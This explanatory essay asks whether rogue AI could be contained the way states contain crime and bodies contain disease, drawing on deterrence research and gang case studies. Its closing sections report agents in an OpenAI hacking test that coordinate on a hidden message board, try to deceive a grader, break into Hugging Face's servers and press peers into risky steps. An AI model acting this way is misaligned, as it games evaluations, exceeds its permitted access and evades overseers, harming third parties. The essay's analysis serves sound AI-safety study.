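# Why crime and disease can be contained, and whether rogue AI could be

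## What keeps crime and disease contained, and why compare them with AI?

Containment means keeping an attacker's numbers and damage within bounds without eliminating the attacker. For example, Italian police have caught a series of Sicilian Mafia bosses since the early 1990s, including Salvatore Riina in 1993 and Matteo Messina Denaro in 2023. The Mafia still extorts money from shopkeepers, but it does not run Italy. Similarly, in most people infected with tuberculosis, immune cells wall off the bacteria in small clumps of tissue, where some can survive for decades without causing illness. Elimination is much rarer. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eliminated worldwide, and doing so took a good vaccine, a global campaign and the luck that the virus infects only humans.

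Some researchers and commentators expect that societies could live with misbehaving AI much as they live with crime and disease. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator, whether inside the developer's systems or outside them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a narrower definition in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where a "potentially rogue AI" is an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The wider definition also covers less severe cases, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

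An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take actions over many steps. The trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Each running instance is called a copy. Thousands of copies can share the same weights while following different instructions, so one copy may go rogue while the others keep working for customers. Compute means the processors and electricity needed to train or run a model, and the weights can't do anything without it.

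### The case for good AI against bad AI

People live among burglars and bacteria, but most get through most days unharmed because police and immune systems are stronger, even though not every human is honest. The argument for the comparison is that rogue AI could be contained in a similar way. Suppose that AI developers succeed most of the time, so that nearly all AI systems do roughly what their operators want, and that these systems run on nearly all of the world's compute. A rogue AI would then be far outnumbered by systems as capable as it is, and could lose to them as a clever thief loses to a police force whose officers are no cleverer than he is. The well-behaved systems would find security flaws first, spot odd network traffic and help people shut down the rogue copies. The argument is attractive mainly because, if it is right, alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what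 people intend) can fail now and then without disaster.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made this case in a January 2024 interview with TIME, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He described the future as "my good AI against your bad AI", and said smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones much as police or armies do. Meta was then releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, and LeCun argued that this openness would speed progress so much that bad actors would always trail behind. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, yet the police still have a legal monopoly on force.

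The answer is half right. A state can keep the peace without owning every weapon, as long as it prevails when it decides to fight. An American police department prevails over a man with a rifle because it can send more officers, more rifles and eventually the National Guard. But a thief and the police can download the same open-weight AI model. Any remaining police advantage then depends on how many copies each side can afford to run and what the police can do away from a computer.

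The incidents of 2026 have not shaken LeCun's confidence. As Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he blames the Hugging Face attack on badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers test their agents, and calls such incidents preventable. He may well be right, but sandboxes are meant to keep agents in, and the comparison with crime matters most for an agent that has already got out. He came closer to that comparison at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed doomsday scenarios by saying that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too. Spam still arrives, but filters catch most of it and email stays usable. This is a fair example of containment, though an easy one, since a message that gets past the filter usually wastes only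 a few seconds of the user's time.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems can now find so many vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an intruder can use) that developers need AI to find and patch them fast enough. Cotra expects that auditors may also need AI to catch AI-run fraud, and that police may need drones to counter assassins' drones. Investigators already need AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, needed it to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts left by the agents in the Hugging Face attack. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's doubts about whether the AI doing the reading was reliable.

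Cotra calls the arrangement "extremely precarious" and does not recommend it. Developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so a flaw that turns one against human control could affect the others too. Misaligned systems might also cooperate with each other even if their goals differed, so an AI defender, unlike a police car, could perhaps join the side it was meant to stop. Cotra also sees a problem even if every system behaves exactly as its developer wishes. The leading companies are currently within a few months of one another, but if AI enormously speeds up AI research, that lead could grow so large that no rival's system could check the leader's, and everyone would depend on one company's AI for protection against that same AI.

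Others borrow from the immune system instead of the police. In *To defend against malicious AI*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nouri (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn the patterns of normal activity, on a power grid for example, and of known attacks. These models would flag deviations and act against them before any human noticed. Banks already use early versions that flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds. Nouri wants the same in laboratories that make DNA to order, where a model would compare each requested sequence with fragments of known pathogens and halt production if it found toxin genes or unusual combinations.

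His attackers are mostly people who misuse AI. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because people fear prison, while a rogue AI has no body to lock up. Even so, the general idea has spread well beyond security specialists, and it appears in the title of an article on the news site Axios, Bomey and Sabin's *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (2026).

People who fear rogue AI accept part of the argument too. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, but he thinks that this probably requires somebody to work out first how to make AI safe. What concerns him most is a sudden jump, in which one new system far exceeds all the others and so has no equals to police it. He adds that society built its protections against crime to stop humans, and that nobody knows how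 well they would hold against a stronger intelligence. (Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is gloomier and expects good AIs to fail against bad ones in many scenarios.)

Bengio also offers a way to see how much hangs on the disagreement. He asks readers to put probabilities on four statements. Statement A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately set such an AI a catastrophic goal. C is that, given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences will protect us anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

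P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If each probability is set at 50%, purely as an illustration, the result is about 19%. Raising P(D) alone to 90% reduces it to under 4%. The comparison with crime and disease is in effect an argument for a high P(D). Someone who finds it convincing can share all of Bengio's other fears about how rogue AIs arise and still not be very worried.

### Four advantages of the defender

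How much weight the comparison deserves depends on why defenders usually win. They have four advantages: they are more capable than attackers, they adapt at least as fast, attackers can multiply only so quickly, and states have a monopoly on force.

The capability gap is the defender's advantage over the attacker in resources, skill and information. Containing crime and containing disease both rely on it. A detective need not be smarter than a burglar, because the detective has colleagues, a laboratory, a database and a publicly funded salary. The body has an enormous advantage over a virus. An influenza virus has genes for about a dozen proteins, while its host has some 20,000 protein-coding genes and more than a trillion immune cells.

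Defenders have less of an advantage in adaptation. Criminals invent new methods, and police and legislators catch up only as fast as people generally learn, which is no faster than the criminals do. A virus, however, can go through many generations in the time it takes a person to get over a cold. Bodies would have lost long ago if their defences could change only through human evolution. They keep up because some immune cells mutate and compete within a single infection, so the defence evolves roughly as fast as the pathogen. The body relies on rapid adaptation far more than the state does.

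States need to do little to limit how fast criminals replicate, because a new criminal takes many years to grow up, and a gang that wants to recruit an adult has to find him, test him and trust him. The body has a harder task. Many bacteria can double in number in under an hour under good conditions, so the immune system has to kill microbes and infected cells faster than new ones appear. Software resembles bacteria in this respect. Bengio points out that an AI system could in principle replicate itself on any number of computers to which it had access, and that the copies could pool what each had learned, which bacteria can do only in a small way and gangs hardly at all.

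A state has a monopoly on force when it is the only body in its territory that may legitimately use violence and can usually prevail when it does. Containing crime depends on this monopoly. The immune system contains disease without one, since immune cells and bacteria both kill in the same tissue and no authority governs them. Disease therefore offers some reassurance to anyone who doubts that governments could keep a monopoly on powerful AI, because it shows that containment can work without one.

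The disease precedent is only partly reassuring, because immune systems often fail. Infections kill millions of people every year. Humanity survives because there are about eight billion people, and one person's death from infection does not entail another's. There are far fewer societies than people, so humanity would have less of this protection if an attack targeted a whole society's computers and institutions. Cybercrime and computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help) fall somewhere between crime and disease. States claim a monopoly on force against the people behind them, but often cannot reach them.

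### How growth and delay decide the outcome

When each successful attack does limited damage, containment depends on whether an attacker produces, on average, more or fewer than one successor before the defence removes it. The defence doesn't have to stop every attack. American police solve only a small minority of burglaries, yet burglary remains contained. Hinton doubts that a defender's greater resources decide the outcome. As Egan reported in *Godfather of AI* (2026), he told a conference in Las Vegas that the attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender every time. He is right where a single success could be a catastrophe, but that standard is too strict for containment in general.

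That average is the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. Suppose each attacker makes *b* new ones a week and survives for *T* weeks. The reproduction number is then

R = b × T.

When *b* is 0.5, each attacker produces a new one every two weeks. If the defence removes attackers after a week and a half on average, R is 0.75. A hundred attackers then leave 75 successors, who leave about 56, who leave about 42, so the population shrinks. If the defence takes twice as long, three weeks, R is 1.5, and the same hundred leave 150 successors, who leave 225, who leave about 338, even though attackers multiply no faster than before. The break-even removal time is 1/*b*, which is two weeks here. Halving the speed of recruitment or copying lowers R exactly as much as halving the time it takes to catch attackers.

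A reproduction number (R) below 1 does not eliminate attackers if new ones keep arriving from elsewhere. Suppose ten arrive in each generation, the time it takes for one set of attackers to be replaced by the next. The population then settles at 10 / (1 − R), where arrivals balance losses. That is 40 attackers at R = 0.75 and 200 at R = 0.95. The defence can tolerate this population as long as R stays well below 1. If R is 1 or higher, the population keeps growing.

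All this assumes a defence already at work. Before it starts, the attackers multiply unchecked, and by the time it responds their number has grown by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time),

where the doubling time is the time in which their number doubles. A gang that takes a year to double grows by about 40% during a six-month investigation, which is a nuisance. An attacker that doubles every week grows sixteenfold during a four-week delay. One that doubles every day grows about 268-million-fold in the same four weeks. Only the ratio matters, so a defence that responds within four days to the daily doubler faces the same sixteenfold growth as one that takes four weeks over the weekly doubler. Real attackers fall short of the largest of these figures, because they run out of recruits, of cells to infect or of compute.

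## Why can states overpower criminal organizations?

Brazil's largest criminal organization, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Capital Command, or PCC), began in the 1990s as a group of prisoners fighting for soap and toilet paper. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, it now has about 40,000 members in and out of prison and operates in nearly 30 countries. Few criminal groups grow so large, yet even the PCC doesn't come close to matching a functioning state.

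Brazil's military police, which despite their name are the state forces that patrol the streets, have 413,300 serving officers, according to the newspaper O Popular. Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *Raio-X das Forças de Segurança Pública do Brasil* (2026) gives one official count of 102,503 municipal guards. Together, there are about 13 officers for every PCC member, not counting detectives, the federal police and roughly 360,000 members of the armed forces. This ratio somewhat overstates the state's advantage, because officers work in shifts, serve more than 200 million people and have other gangs to deal with. About a third of the military police posts authorized by law are also vacant.

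The gap in money is at least as wide. Brazil spent R$124.8 billion on public security in 2022 (Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública, 2023), or about $24 billion at that year's exchange rate. Estimates of the PCC's revenue run to about $1 billion a year. Nobody audits the PCC, so that figure could be far too low, but even if its revenue were three times as high, the state would still outspend it eight to one. The state's income is also steadier. A gang has to pay its members from the proceeds of crime, whereas a government can lose an engagement and still fund the next one with taxes from the whole population, including millions of people who would never take part in a fight.

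Courts and legal powers multiply what the officers can do. On August 28, 2025, Brazil launched Operation Carbono Oculto against the PCC's money laundering. At least 1,400 officers carried out 200 search and arrest warrants against 350 people and companies in ten states, according to C4ADS's *Billion-Dollar Blind Spot* (2025). A gang can also search houses and hold people, but it has to frighten each of them into complying, while a bank clerk who receives a court order normally complies without being threatened.

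### Escalation, and where it fails

The idea of a monopoly on force comes from the sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined a state by its successful claim to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Under this definition, only the state can grant permission to use force. Other people may use it as far as the state permits, for instance in self-defence, and criminals use it without permission.

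A state overpowers a criminal organization by escalating. If a gang drives off two officers, twenty can come back, and after them the army. At every step the gang must either give up or find more fighters, and it runs out of fighters before the state does. Most arrests end at the first step, without any shooting, because nearly everyone can foresee the last one. But the threat fails if the reserves don't exist or can't arrive in time, or if the government decides that winning isn't worth it.

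On October 17, 2019, a few dozen Mexican soldiers and national guardsmen detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, in Culiacán, the home city of the Sinaloa cartel. Within hours, hundreds of gunmen had blocked the roads with burning vehicles, taken soldiers hostage and attacked the housing where soldiers' families lived. The government ordered its men to let Guzmán go, and President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said that one arrest was not worth the lives of the city's people. Mexico had more than enough troops, but they were elsewhere, and the cartel could hurt civilians before reinforcements could arrive. In January 2023 the army returned before dawn with helicopters and many more soldiers, seized Guzmán and flew him to Mexico City the same day. The state took more than three years to prevail, and ten soldiers and 19 suspected gunmen died in the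 second operation, more people than in the first.

Haiti had no such reserves. Its government had disbanded the army in 1995 and had barely begun to rebuild it, and about 10,000 police officers served more than 11 million people. The gangs of Port-au-Prince had spent years fighting one another, which had helped the state. In early 2024 they joined forces in an alliance called Viv Ansanm ("Living Together"), stormed the capital's two main prisons, freed more than 4,000 inmates and forced the airport to close. Prime Minister Ariel Henry, who was abroad, could not get home and resigned. A Kenyan-led police mission began to arrive that June but never came near its planned strength of 2,500. In 2025 United Nations officials estimated that gangs controlled up to 90% of the capital, and that September the Security Council authorized a larger force of up to 5,550 people to replace the mission. The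 state lost much of its advantage over the gangs because it was already weak and they stopped weakening each other.

### Deterrence and prison

Overpowering people is expensive, and a state that had to do it every day would soon struggle to keep it up. States mostly rely on deterrence instead, meaning that people refrain from crime because they expect to be caught or punished. Incapacitation works whatever a person expects or wants, because someone in a cell cannot rob anyone on the street.

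In *Deterrence* (2017), which restates his 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. One of his examples is Denmark in September 1944, when the occupying German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends much less on whether police are on the street, changed less. In Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomized experiment that doubled police patrols, on average, at some of the city's worst addresses and junctions. Calls about crime fell by between 6% and 13% compared with similar places.

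The evidence that harsher penalties deter crime is weaker. Young people in Florida face much harsher penalties from their 18th birthday, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. The law seemed to reduce their arrests by about 20%, but the extra years in prison probably far outweighed the benefit. Some penalty is still necessary. In one experiment, people paid overdue fines much more readily when they faced a near-certain short spell in jail. Nagin argues that adding years to an already long sentence does little to deter crime.

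He also explains how burglary can stay contained when police solve so few burglaries. Arrests per burglary measure the risk only at the houses that burglars chose to enter. They leave out every house that a burglar passed by because there was a patrol car outside or a neighbour at the window. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as sentinels, through their presence, and much less by solving crimes afterwards. (All this assumes an offender who minds being caught, which nobody can take for granted in an AI.)

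Most of this research concerns individual offenders rather than organizations. The best-known attempt to deter gangs is Boston's Operation Ceasefire, in which police gathered members of youth gangs and warned them that any serious violence would lead to every available legal penalty against the whole gang. Other cities copied the idea. Nagin accepts that it shows promise, but notes that early reports from High Point, North Carolina, found very large effects, while later estimates were much more modest.

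Incapacitation could prevent a great deal of crime if states locked up the most active offenders early, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research agency of the US Department of Justice, reports that 2% to 5% of offenders commit half of all crimes or more. Long sentences also keep many people in prison past the age at which they would have stopped offending. And prison does not always incapacitate. The PCC grew up inside prisons, and its imprisoned members still settle disputes on the outside.

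El Salvador accepted those drawbacks and locked up nearly everyone it suspected. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the legislature suspended several constitutional rights at President Nayib Bukele's request. Police could then hold people for 15 days instead of three before bringing them to a judge, without telling them why or letting them see a lawyer. The legislature has renewed the measure month after month. By 2025 police and soldiers had arrested more than 85,000 people, over 1% of the population. The official homicide rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 1.9 in 2024. That count leaves out people killed by the security forces, and the rate had already fallen from over 100 in 2015, partly during secret truces between governments and gangs. Even so, the gangs lost control of neighbourhoods where they had collected extortion money for decades.

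Before the crackdown, the gangs probably had more members than El Salvador had police and soldiers combined, so comparing numbers, as with Brazil, would have predicted the wrong winner. The gangs were lightly armed, and their members lived at home, where the police could reach them. The government could strike across the whole country at once and had prisons to hold the people it caught.

The policy severely violated people's rights. The government has released thousands of people it had wrongly detained, and human rights groups have documented torture and hundreds of deaths in custody. Part of the injustice came from poor information. Police arrested people because of tattoos, where they lived, or an anonymous phone call, and many of them belonged to no gang. Prosecutors can try hundreds of defendants together. Other politicians in the region now offer voters the same policy. *Crime, violence,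 and the reshaping of politics in the Americas*, an article published by the British Academy, warns that its spread weakens accountability even in countries with different problems.

### Information from the public

A state needs much less force if it knows exactly who its enemies are. Their neighbours usually know, but they may not tell the state. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) studied this problem in the Iraqi insurgency, using a model built on earlier work about American street gangs.

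The model has three players. The government chooses how much to spend on services, *g*, and how much military effort to make, *m*. The rebels choose how much violence to attempt, *v*. The community then decides how much information to share, *i*, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The probability that the government controls the area is

P(control) = h(m) × i,

where *h(m)* rises towards 1 as military effort grows. Because the two terms multiply, no amount of effort helps if the community says nothing. With *i* at zero, the probability of control is zero, however many soldiers the government sends.

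People in the model inform when it pays them to. Under government control they receive the services but have to put up with a government they may dislike, and *n* measures how much they prefer the rebels. Under rebel control they get no services and suffer from the violence. So they inform when

g + v > n.

People are more likely to inform on rebels when the government provides better services or the rebels are more violent, so the rebels have a reason to limit their violence. Even a government that does not care about the community has a reason to provide services, because it gets information in return. Services also expose informers less than cash would, because a neighbour who suddenly has money is easy to identify, while a new water pump benefits everyone.

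Berman and his co-authors tested the model on 104 Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2008, using military records of about 169,000 attacks and data on about 30,000 small reconstruction projects worth $3.1 billion. When they compared changes within each district from one half-year to the next, more spending went with fewer attacks. Districts that received more money had more attacks overall because American commanders were sending money to the most violent places.

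Nearly all of the effect came after the start of 2007, when American troops moved out of large bases and into neighbourhoods. From then on, each extra dollar spent per resident was associated with about 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, against an average of 59 for the whole period. Projects of $50,000 or less were almost six times as effective per dollar as the programme as a whole. Berman and colleagues suggest this was because local officers could approve small projects themselves and knew better what people wanted.

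The evidence for the role of information is indirect. The data cover attacks and spending but not tips, and the extra troops and new tactics of 2007 may account for some of the improvement. *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, a later study of Afghanistan, judged reconstruction spending there ineffective. But the events in Anbar province fit the model well. Residents had known for years who the insurgents were, while American forces had the firepower to defeat the insurgents but could not identify them. In 2006 local leaders began to share what they knew, and after a brief rise, violence fell steadily through the following year.

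### Gangs that rule under a stronger state

Gangs run many neighbourhoods even though states are much stronger. In a 2020 survey of 18 Latin American countries, about 14% of respondents said that local criminal groups kept order or reduced crime where they lived. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this corresponds to between 77 and 101 million people. The true number may well be higher, because a more detailed survey in Colombia found 15% where the regional one had found 9%, and interviewers had trouble getting into gang areas.

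These groups seldom try to overthrow the state or break away from it, and police or soldiers can usually enter their territory when they choose, though sometimes they have to shoot their way in. Gangs also do not rule mainly where the state is absent. Among survey respondents who reported a criminal group nearby, those who said the group kept order had more confidence in the government and thought the police were less corrupt than those who said it did not. The survey cannot establish why, but one plausible reason is that a gang selling drugs on a corner bans robbery nearby because robberies bring police. The gang would have less reason to do this if it expected to defeat the police.

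Residents under gang rule also keep some power. In *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020), Lessing notes that they may still vote and pay taxes, and may inform on a gang to punish it for abusing them. The state's greater strength therefore protects them a little even where police rarely appear, because the gang knows that residents could call the police.

Most gangs have another reason to leave the state standing: they live off the society it maintains. Brazilian authorities allege that the PCC's network used about 1,000 petrol stations, which took in R$52 billion between 2020 and 2024. According to the law firm Willkie's digest of official statements (2025), the group also had at least 40 investment funds, four ethanol plants and a port terminal. Petrol stations need drivers with wages and roads to drive on, and investment funds need a currency that holds its value. If the Brazilian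 state collapsed, the PCC would lose much of its fortune. Haiti's Viv Ansanm is closer to an exception, since its best-known leader, Jimmy Chérizier, has demanded a place in talks about who governs the country. But its members also live largely on ransoms and tolls from road traffic.

Criminals' dependence on the legal economy limits what they want and gives the state something to seize. A gang's petrol station, for example, has an address, a tax number and a bank account that a judge can quickly freeze. But the same businesses also give criminals a way into government, so a gang that could never defeat the police may still be able to bribe the officials who direct them. Prosecutors in São Paulo accuse the PCC of winning municipal contracts and meddling in local elections.

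## Why do criminal organizations stay small, and would copies of an AI?

Most criminals who work together do so in groups of a few people, and the groups seldom last long. The PCC is a rare exception. The economist Peter Reuter looked for the reasons in *Disorganized Crime*, his 1983 study of illegal bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game (an illegal lottery) in New York. He found many small businesses competing with one another, though many people at the time believed the Mafia ran these trades as monopolies. Mafiosi earned money by settling the businesses' disputes.

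He argued that they stayed small because they were illegal. A bookmaker can't sue a customer who refuses to pay. He can't easily borrow from a bank either, because he has no accounts to show an auditor and the police may seize whatever he buys with the money. Anyone he hires could give evidence against him, so he tells each employee as little as possible, which makes them hard to supervise, particularly in another city. He can't rely on contracts when hiring strangers, as a legal firm can, so he is safer hiring people he already knows, and that limits how many he can hire.

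The danger grows quickly with numbers. Suppose that each accomplice has a 5% chance of getting caught and talking in any one year. With *n* accomplices, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 23% for five accomplices and 92% for fifty. Large groups reduce the damage by making sure that most members can name only a few others. But one arrest often leads to more, because the police now have a suspect's phone and can offer him a shorter sentence in exchange for names. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso whose rivals had killed several of his relatives, began talking to prosecutors in 1984. His evidence helped them convict more than 300 people in a single trial.

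Criminals need partners, but any stranger could be an informant or an undercover officer. *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, examines how criminals decide whom to trust. Anyone can claim to be a criminal, so they rely on signals that are much harder for an impostor to give than for a real criminal. A long prison record is one example, since few undercover officers would spend years in prison to maintain their cover. A newcomer can also commit a serious crime in front of his new partners, which gives them evidence they can use against him. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent about five years among New York mafiosi under the name Donnie Brasco. The FBI pulled him out in 1981, after the mafiosi had told him to kill a man. Such tests keep out some infiltrators, but they take time, so a group that relies on them grows slowly.

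Even criminals who trust each other have to decide how much to communicate. *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks* (Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit, 2007) compares a drug-importing ring in Montreal with the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The traffickers had to move one consignment after another, so the people at the centre of the ring were in constant contact, which made them efficient but easier to trace. The hijackers had a single task and a long time to prepare for it, so they could manage with few contacts. In the network analyst Valdis Krebs's map of their ties, drawn from news reports, two hijackers were on average nearly five links apart. That made them hard to trace, but a group organized this way could not have run a weekly drug shipment.

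### Recruits, arrests and killings in Mexico

Mexico's cartels are much larger than anything Reuter found in New York. In 2023 Rafael Prieto-Curiel, Gian Maria Campedelli and Alejandro Hope published a model of them in the journal *Science*, under the title *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*. It treats each of 150 cartels as a population that gains and loses members:

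change in membership = recruits − arrests − killings by rivals − dropouts.

Prieto-Curiel and his co-authors modeled how cartels gain and lose members, and fitted the model to data on killings, disappearances and imprisonment from 2012 to 2022. In the model, a cartel recruits in proportion to its size. It loses more people to its rivals when both it and they are large, and a growing share of its members drop out as it expands, because big groups are harder to hold together.

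They estimate that cartel membership grew from about 115,000 to about 175,000 over that decade. In 2021 the cartels recruited roughly 370 people a week, while rivals killed about 125 members and the state locked up about 110. Ignoring dropouts, the reproduction number was 370/235, or about 1.6. If police doubled their arrests to 220 a week, it would fall to about 1.07, and the cartels would still grow. If recruitment fell by half, to 185 a week, it would fall to about 0.79, and the cartels would shrink.

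Cutting recruitment also works better than increasing arrests in the full model, where killings change with the size of the cartels. If nothing changes, the model predicts 26% more members and 40% more killings by 2027 than in 2022. Doubling arrests reduces those increases to 6% and 8%, while halving recruitment cuts membership by 11% and killings by 25%. Even if nobody joined, killings would still take about three years to return to their 2012 level.

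These numbers are less certain than they look. Nobody has a list of cartel members, so the estimates depend on data about people who were killed, went missing or went to prison, and on a decision about who counts as a member. A teenager who is occasionally paid to watch a road could reasonably be counted or left out. The model also treats arrests only as a way of removing members, so it leaves out the people who never join a cartel because they fear prison. And it doesn't show how a government could halve recruitment, which is much harder than ordering more arrests.

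Other large groups have built substitutes for the institutions that criminals lack. In *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019), Benjamin Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis studied hundreds of documents that Brazilian authorities had seized from the PCC. The organization supplied drugs to its dealers on credit and kept detailed records of debts and misconduct. It usually punished offenders without violence, and its penalties were effective because other members knew about them and thought them fair. These practices gave the PCC something like courts and credit ratings, and helped it spread across Brazil. But its records also contained a great deal of evidence against it.

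Japan's yakuza grew even larger by hardly hiding. Police counted about 184,000 members in 1963, and for decades the gangs had offices with nameplates and members with business cards. They avoided the usual limits on size largely because the state tolerated them. From 1992 the state passed laws against them, and local rules later penalized companies that did business with them. By 2024 police counted fewer than 20,000 members and associates.

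### What a copy does without

Several of these limits don't apply to copies of an AI model. Copies need no wages or training, and nobody has to find them or judge whether they can keep a secret. In the cartel model, this would mean replacing slow recruitment with a supply of trained members limited only by compute.

Trust also looks easier for copies of an AI. A bookmaker has to worry that his clerk's goals differ from his own. One might expect copies with the same weights to have the same goals, in which case a thousand of them would need no contracts, and none would inform on the others.

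But an agent's goals also depend on its instructions, and even identical instructions can set copies against each other. If two copies each have the goal "pass my test", each is trying to pass a different test. When one can pass only by making the other fail, their goals conflict even though they share weights. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence of how copies behave, one with compatible tasks and the other with incompatible ones.

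### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent had to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, each supposedly in isolation. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

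Two investigations describe what happened. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers mainly what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published it after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text but did not pay them.

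No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, according to OpenAI, and many of those were probably impossible because the named flaw couldn't be used to break in. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and discovered that they could leave notes for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents had been doing the same during training since May. An earlier set of notes disappeared on July 6, when OpenAI replaced the service because the agents' heavy use had made it stop working.

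Late on July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its exercise was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on the new message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

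The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive that grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

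A second agent, working on the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 but with a much larger compute budget, took over its notes and began to organize the work, sending out hundreds of assignments. Other agents passed parts of these on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this organizer. Agents claimed tasks, asked others to hold off, and vetoed plans they thought dangerous. The system was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

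Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for thousands of organizations, and some agents hoped that its private files would reveal how the grader worked. On July 10 one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers, and by the early hours of July 12 they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part in all.

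Most of the attack ended around 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has fully explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. During those days the agents did not find a general way to fool the imagined grader.

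### How agents recruited each other, and why a few refused

The attack needed very little recruiting. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. For 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given in their written reasoning. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had received an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The researchers did not have time to check this sorting carefully, but it fits what the agents did. Each agent expected to benefit from what the others found, and could use a discovery without leaving less for the rest, whereas thieves have to divide their loot, which is one reason they quarrel.

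Persuasion mattered more for experiments that were likely to wreck the exercise of whichever agent ran them. The organizer told certain agents to recruit others that had little budget left, or that had already seen their flag by illicit means and so believed they could no longer pass. One agent agreed to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told the reluctant agent that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and apparently went through with it. Another volunteer announced an experiment that it knew might shut it down for good and never reported back. The others warned each other not to repeat that experiment.

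People seldom make sacrifices like these for someone they met days ago. The copies may have valued each other's success because they were so alike, but their training offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents had also learned to use improvised channels and been rewarded for it. An agent given an assignment by a peer may therefore have treated it much like an instruction from a user. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board and joined the same attack, so the cooperation did not depend on identical weights.

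The agents' generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments prepared to run it on itself, estimated the danger to its own result, and deleted its work minutes before handing in. Wijk and colleagues also found a few cases in which one agent openly offered help on condition that the other return it. But they saw no agents that clearly relied on others' work without contributing.

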